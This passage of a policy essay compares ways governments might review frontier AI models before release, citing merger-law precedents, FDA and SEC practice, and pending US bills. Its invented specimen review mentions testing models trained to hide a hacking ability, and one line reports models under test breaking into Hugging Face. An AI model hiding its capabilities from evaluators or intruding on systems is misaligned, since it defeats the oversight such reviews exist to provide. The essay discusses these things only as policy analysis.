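| Private talks | "We worked closely with the government before release." | Officials tested the model and were satisfied | Unclear, because outsiders can't see what officials knew |
| 30-day notice | "We completed the federal review period without objection." | Officials looked and found nothing wrong | The developer, and an agency that could have objected |
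| Published findings | "The government tested our model and published the results." | Whatever the results show, or a general pass if the buyer doesn't read them | The developer for the release, the reviewers for errors in their tests |
| Explicit approval | "The government approved our model." | The government found the model safe | The agency along with the developer |

The release of GPT-5.6 came close to the private-talks design. The developer's statement would be true whether officials spent a month or an afternoon on the model. If the model later did harm, the developer could point out that officials had seen it, officials could reply that they had never given permission, and both could be right. The one advantage of private talks is that a developer may show officials an embarrassing weakness if it knows nobody will publish it.

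A notice rule gives officials a deadline and the power to object, but it lets a model through if nobody reviews it. In the earlier worked example, the risk from a model that drew no objection was 4.5 percent when all models were tested and 7.4 percent when only half were. If a model caused harm, the public could blame the agency for failing to object, but it would be hard to hold any one official responsible because no one would have signed an approval.

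Published findings let a buyer compare what was tested with how it plans to use the model. A bank could see that reviewers had tested whether the model could break into computers but not how it handled customer records. If the bank ignored the report and was then harmed by a danger listed as untested, it would share the blame. But many buyers will not read the report, and they may treat "the government tested it" much like an approval.

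Explicit approval is the only one of these designs under which a model could accurately be called "approved". If officials haven't decided by March 31, the model stays off the market, so nobody can mistake their silence for permission. This design also requires someone to examine every model, which in the example lowers the 7.4 percent to 4.5. But if reviewers already run the same tests on every model, their approval gives no more information than their failure to object.

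Requiring approval would also give reviewers a reason to be slow, because officials who approve a harmful model can expect public anger, while few people notice what they lose when officials delay a useful one. Developers, in turn, would have a reason to ask for protection from lawsuits, as the makers of approved medical devices successfully did.

### The meaning of a lapse in merger law

American merger control has used a 30-day notice rule since 1976. Under the premerger section of the U.S. Code (2017), companies planning a large enough deal must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, then wait 30 days. If either agency asks for more information, it can extend the wait until 30 days after the companies supply it. The agencies can also end the wait early, in which case they publish a notice that neither intends to act within the period. The filings stay confidential.

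Congress provided that the agencies' failure to act on a merger "shall not bar any proceeding or any action" against it "at any time" under other laws. Two companies can therefore merge lawfully on day 31 and be sued over it years later.

In August 2021 the FTC announced that it could no longer fully investigate every deal in time because filings had surged. It had begun sending form letters to companies whose deals it had not finished investigating, warning them that the investigation remained open, that it might later find the deal unlawful, and that companies that went ahead did so "at their own risk".

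Christine Wilson, a Republican FTC commissioner, objected within a week, complaining in the *Statement of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson* (2021) that the merger-review system was "suffering death by a thousand cuts". The law firm Paul, Weiss (2021) pointed out that a letter probably would not excuse a company from completing a deal it had signed, because few merger contracts made completion depend on the absence of an open investigation. A company that took the warning seriously might have had to complete the deal anyway.

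Bloomberg later sued to obtain the letters, and its 2024 story ran in The Day as *Pfizer, Thermo Fisher among 200 companies warned by FTC over acquisitions*. The FTC sent at least 204 letters between June 2021 and July 2022, equal to about 2.6 percent of the merger filings it received then. Most deals produce two filings, one from the buyer and one from the seller, so the letters may have concerned only about a hundred deals. When the story ran, the FTC had not tried to break up any of those deals.

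In March 2022, the FTC told Pfizer in a letter that its review of the company's $6.7 billion purchase of Arena Pharmaceuticals was "ongoing". Two days later, Pfizer announced that it had completed the deal. When Bloomberg asked about this, Pfizer answered that the FTC had "allowed the 30 day waiting period to expire following their review", although the FTC had told it that the review was not finished.

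Letters like these should make an agency's silence more informative. If the agency writes to every company whose file it has not finished reading, a company that hears nothing can reasonably assume that its review is finished. But the FTC's letters may not have been a very reliable sign that an investigation was still open. Noah Phillips, another Republican commissioner, said in 2022 that the agency had sent some of them before it had "even begun to conduct an investigation". Republican staff on a House committee reported testimony from FTC managers that investigations did not continue after the letters went out. Both accounts come from political opponents of the FTC's leadership at the time, but if they are right, the companies were sensible to ignore the warnings.

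The letters have probably become rare, but it is unclear whether they have stopped. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that the FTC was sending fewer by 2024. In June 2025 Bill Rinner, then a senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, promised that the division would not send them. In *DAAG Bill Rinner's Remarks to the GW-Milbank Antitrust Salon* (2025), he called it "a sorry state of counseling" if clients believed that the end of the waiting period meant "clearance" or "approval". Steptoe's *Merger Enforcement Under Trump* (2025), a law firm's review, reports his promise under the heading "No More Warning Letters", but it cites only Rinner, who did not speak for the FTC, and the FTC seems to have made no such announcement.

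Rinner may be right about companies with good antitrust lawyers, but plenty of other people make the mistake. In August 2012 the FTC (2012) closed its investigation of Facebook's plan to buy Instagram without taking action, and announced that the deal "may now proceed as proposed". It cautioned the companies that closing the investigation was not a finding that no violation had occurred. Adweek, a trade magazine, ran the headline *FTC issues approval for Facebook-Instagram deal to move forward*. Even a federal court has described an acquisition as "reviewed and approved" by regulators, and Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce quotes the passage to argue for leaving old mergers alone.

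The FTC eventually sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta (2024) complained, under the heading "No Sale Is Ever Final", that the agency had reviewed both purchases years earlier and let them close. That did not stop the suit, but the passage of time helped Meta win before the trial judge in November 2025. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Meta Victory in FTC Case*, the judge held that the FTC had to show that Meta had monopoly power now, and that its power at the time of the purchases was not enough.

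An agency can therefore keep the right to object later, but its objection may be much harder to win. Delay could do more harm with AI, because once people have downloaded a model's weights, no agency can recover every copy.

### Six rules for the review of a model

The easiest rule to write would define what it means for a review period to lapse. Congress has enacted one for mergers, and another in the Securities Exchange Act for any "failure to act" by the SEC. For AI, the rule could state that the end of the access period is not a finding about the model and does not stop officials from acting later. Executive Order 14409 has no such provision. Adding one would help lawyers, but the Pfizer and Adweek examples show that it might do little to change what anyone else says.

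Buyers would learn more from a written result than from silence. METR published one for GPT-5.6, with its own caveats. Government reviewers could do the same by the day of release, stating which dangers they tested for, what access they had, how long they took and what they left out. They would need to use the same list of dangers for every model, or they could quietly drop the ones they had no time to test. If they had not finished, they would publish that too, so that customers would know. The FTC sent its warning about unfinished reviews only to the merging companies. The main weakness of this design is that officials would have to admit the gaps in their own work publicly, and this year the administration told CAISI to pause its reports.

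Congress could also forbid developers to state or imply that the government has approved their models, as the FDA does for makers of cleared medical devices. Any advertisement that mentioned government testing would have to link to the written result. The link matters because a seller can mislead people just by saying, accurately, that officials examined the firm, as Madoff's investors found. The FTC is the obvious enforcer. Since 2024 it has had a rule against misrepresenting a government endorsement, which probably covers the crudest claims already. But a ban on sellers would not cover journalists, who were mostly responsible for presenting GPT-5.6's review as an approval. The agency would also need time to enforce the ban, and the FDA has seldom cited its device rule in warning letters.

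Withdrawn submissions need their own rule. The FDA has promised to give reasons when it stops evaluating a food ingredient at a company's request. If a developer withdrew a model from review and released it anyway, officials could publish the withdrawal date and any unresolved questions. By waiting until release, they would keep the developer's plans confidential, and they would publish nothing if the developer abandoned the model. But while review stays voluntary, a developer that expects trouble can avoid the rule by never submitting. Officials would also have to judge whether a slightly retrained model with a new name was the one withdrawn.

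A result should expire when the model or its safeguards change, much as an SEC no-action letter stops protecting a company that departs from the plan it described. Reviewers could record a list of the safeguards and a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if the files do. But developers update their products constantly, so under a strict rule most results would expire within weeks, and a developer might even delay a security fix to keep its result valid. Officials could exempt changes that only strengthen a safeguard, but then they would have to rely largely on the developer's word about which changes those are.

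The last rule concerns lawsuits. Makers of cleared devices have argued both that clearance blocks a suit and that jurors should hear about it. For AI, Congress could specify that a review never bars a suit and that a developer may not use the mere fact of a review as evidence of safety, though a judge could admit the written result. Jurors would then hear that four people tested the model's hacking skills for 18 days, which is harder to misread than "the government reviewed it". Developers might reasonably object that they would provide evidence to anyone who sued them and get no protection in return, so some would refuse to take part.

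### A specimen result

Here is how a written result might read for an invented model, Osprey 2, from an invented company, Barrow Labs:

> We tested whether Osprey 2 can help someone break into computer systems. We did not test whether it can help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or whether its medical, legal and financial advice is safe. If you plan to use it for such advice, you will need other evidence. Four testers worked with the model for 18 days, from April 6 to April 23, 2027. They could use it with its safeguards on and off, but could not examine its weights or training data. The model completed 11 of 40 simulated attacks on company networks with the safeguards off, and 2 of 40 with them on. To check our methods, we tested five models that we had trained to hide this ability, and caught four. Barrow Labs changed the safeguards on April 29, and we have not tested the new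 ones, so the results with the safeguards on no longer apply to the product on sale. We do not approve or refuse models, and Barrow Labs decided to release this one. Any advertisement that mentions our tests must link to this page.

The gaps come first, with a reason to care about them, because an explanation worked better than a bare disclaimer in the experiments on drug and mutual fund warnings. The sentence about approval is accurate but comes last, so a reader who stops before it still knows that nobody tested the medical advice.

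A careful buyer can see from the numbers how weak the evidence is. If the simulated attacks were independent, 2 successes in 40 would be consistent with a true success rate from under 1 percent to about 17 percent. Catching four of five planted models is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 28 percent. Many buyers would not calculate these ranges, so a real result should probably include them.

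If the reviewers had run out of time, the document could be two sentences long: "We had access to Osprey 2 for 30 days and did not complete any of our tests. You should not treat this model as examined by the government."

### Proposals for outside assessors and new laws

Mingyan Liu's October 2026 proposal for the Federation of American Scientists keeps the framework of Executive Order 14409 but adds an outside check on the NSA director. The Defense Department would designate assessors from the federally funded research and development centers, organizations such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory that do technical work for the government under long-term contracts. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

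Liu argues that these centers would have no stake in the outcome, because their contracts restrict outside work and they don't depend on developers for money. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, which would keep the added cost manageable. NIST would also publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

The proposal would probably make the reviews more accurate, but it would tell customers little more about them. The assessors would check a classified process, so a buyer would still see only that the model had been released. The centers are also more independent of the developers than of the government, since they have worked for the agencies whose judgment they would be checking.

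Others want to go beyond the order. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argued that it provides the framework for a workable system but does not make it mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, was more critical, objecting that the order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. Legislation could address both objections, and members of Congress produced several plans in the second half of 2026.

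The FRONTIER Act came first, in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original version, which would have required independent audits, incident reports and model cards (short public descriptions of a model). A Senate draft followed in September. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that it would let the government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released the principles described in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

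In November the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published an outline, which the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026) announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*. A discussion draft came soon after. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared it on December 4 with the revised FRONTIER Act and with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act:

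| Bill | Who would test models | What would control release |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | A license, with approval required before release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organizations | A government power to block, with no binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, and a power for the commerce secretary to block |

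All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would cover models that a company uses only internally, and it would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain abilities.

The important detail for a buyer is whether an official must sign a finding before a model goes on sale. The MONITOR Act would require an approval. If the government can only block models, buyers will again have to interpret its silence about the models it doesn't block. That silence would be more reassuring than today's, because everyone would know that officials could have stopped the release. Whatever bill passes could avoid this by requiring officials to publish a result for every model they decide not to block.

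The SAFE AI Act would create a temporary version of the same problem. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, a developer could truthfully say that the secretary had the power to halt its model and had not used it, even if nobody had run the new tests.

The White House is moving faster than Congress on outside safety audits. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside auditors. Developers could easily advertise hiring an auditor as if they had passed an audit.

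### The argument over FDA-style approval

Under approval regulation, a developer must show that a product is safe before the government allows its sale. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine whether American courts would accept such a system for AI. They think it could prevent an emergency instead of responding to one, and they draw on three existing agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design separately from the right to manufacture copies of it. The FDA oversees a drug from laboratory research to monitoring after sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a permit to build a reactor and a separate license to operate it. An AI regulator could likewise control training, the release of a model's weights, and customers' access to it over the internet.

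The First Amendment is probably not a serious obstacle to an approval requirement. Mark and Scher conclude that it probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not the weights. Even where it applies, they expect courts to accept an approval requirement as an administrative restraint with enough procedural safeguards. They are less optimistic about proposals to classify AI research, which courts would presume unconstitutional unless the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

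Administrative law would also require Congress to pass a new statute, because courts do not let agencies claim power over major questions without clear authority. Ordinary rulemaking might be too slow for a field that changes this quickly. Mark and Scher add that regulators should define what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins. A law that left this out would risk the kind of confusion that surrounded GPT-5.6.

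In a 2024 paper, Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell doubted that a simple copy of the FDA would work for AI. A drug is a definite product, but it is hard to say where an AI model ends and the software around it begins. The harms from AI are deeply uncertain and may spread from one system to another, and several companies may contribute to the same product. They thought that better testing methods and experience with milder rules could overcome some of these difficulties.

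Daniel Lyons rejects the idea more firmly in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute. Lyons argues that a drug's chemistry is fixed and its risks are measurable, while a model can behave unpredictably across a nearly endless range of uses. If developers can't eliminate their own models' errors, Lyons reasons, an official can't certify the models as safe, and a certificate would give "at most a false sense of security". Lyons also expects the cost of approval to protect established companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic from new competitors.

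The point about competition is strong, and the bills' sponsors will need to answer it. The point about false security is weaker as an argument against approval in particular. If even a formal test can't establish that a model is safe, a private test with no published result establishes less, yet it still reassures people. Lyons would rely on developers' own testing, with lawsuits to hold them accountable. Anthropic did hold back its Mythos model in April 2026 after its own tests showed what the model could do, but three months later models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Lawsuits also come after the harm, which is a serious limitation if the harm could be very large.

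### Cost, secrecy and over-reading

Developers have reason to worry about delay. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that public release usually follows release to trusted partners, so customers may wait well beyond the order's 30 days, reduced from a proposed 90. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reports doubts about what developers get in exchange.

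Requiring a written result need not lengthen the wait before release, because the deadline can apply to the officials' report and leave the release date unchanged. On the thirtieth day, officials would publish whatever they had, even if it was only a statement that they had not finished. Writing the report takes a few days of staff time, which costs little compared with the tests. Requiring approval can hold up a product for as long as officials have doubts. If they took as long as the FDA used to take over petitions for food ingredients, a model would be obsolete long before they decided.

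It is fair to object to publishing every finding about hacking, because a report that explained how a model broke into a network would help criminals repeat it. But reviewers can usually state that they tested for hacking, for how long and with what access, without describing an attack. They could withhold the hacking results for every model, good or bad, so that nobody could infer anything from a missing result, but then buyers would learn nothing about the danger the government tests most carefully.

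Experiments on supplements mostly suggest that disclaimers don't work, which is a good reason not to rely on a sentence saying that the government has approved nothing. They are weaker evidence against describing what reviewers left out, although nobody has tested such a description for AI. The experiment proposed earlier could test the Osprey 2 text before any agency adopted it, and would cost little compared with a single federal review.

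Explicit approval may be the result that people most easily read too much into. Many people already overestimate what the FDA's approval of a drug means. An AI regulator would have less evidence than the FDA has, and the public might trust it just as much. The regulator could reduce the problem by approving a model for a stated use, as the FDA does with drugs. If officials approved Osprey 2 for writing software, a hospital would then see that using it to advise patients was the hospital's own decision.
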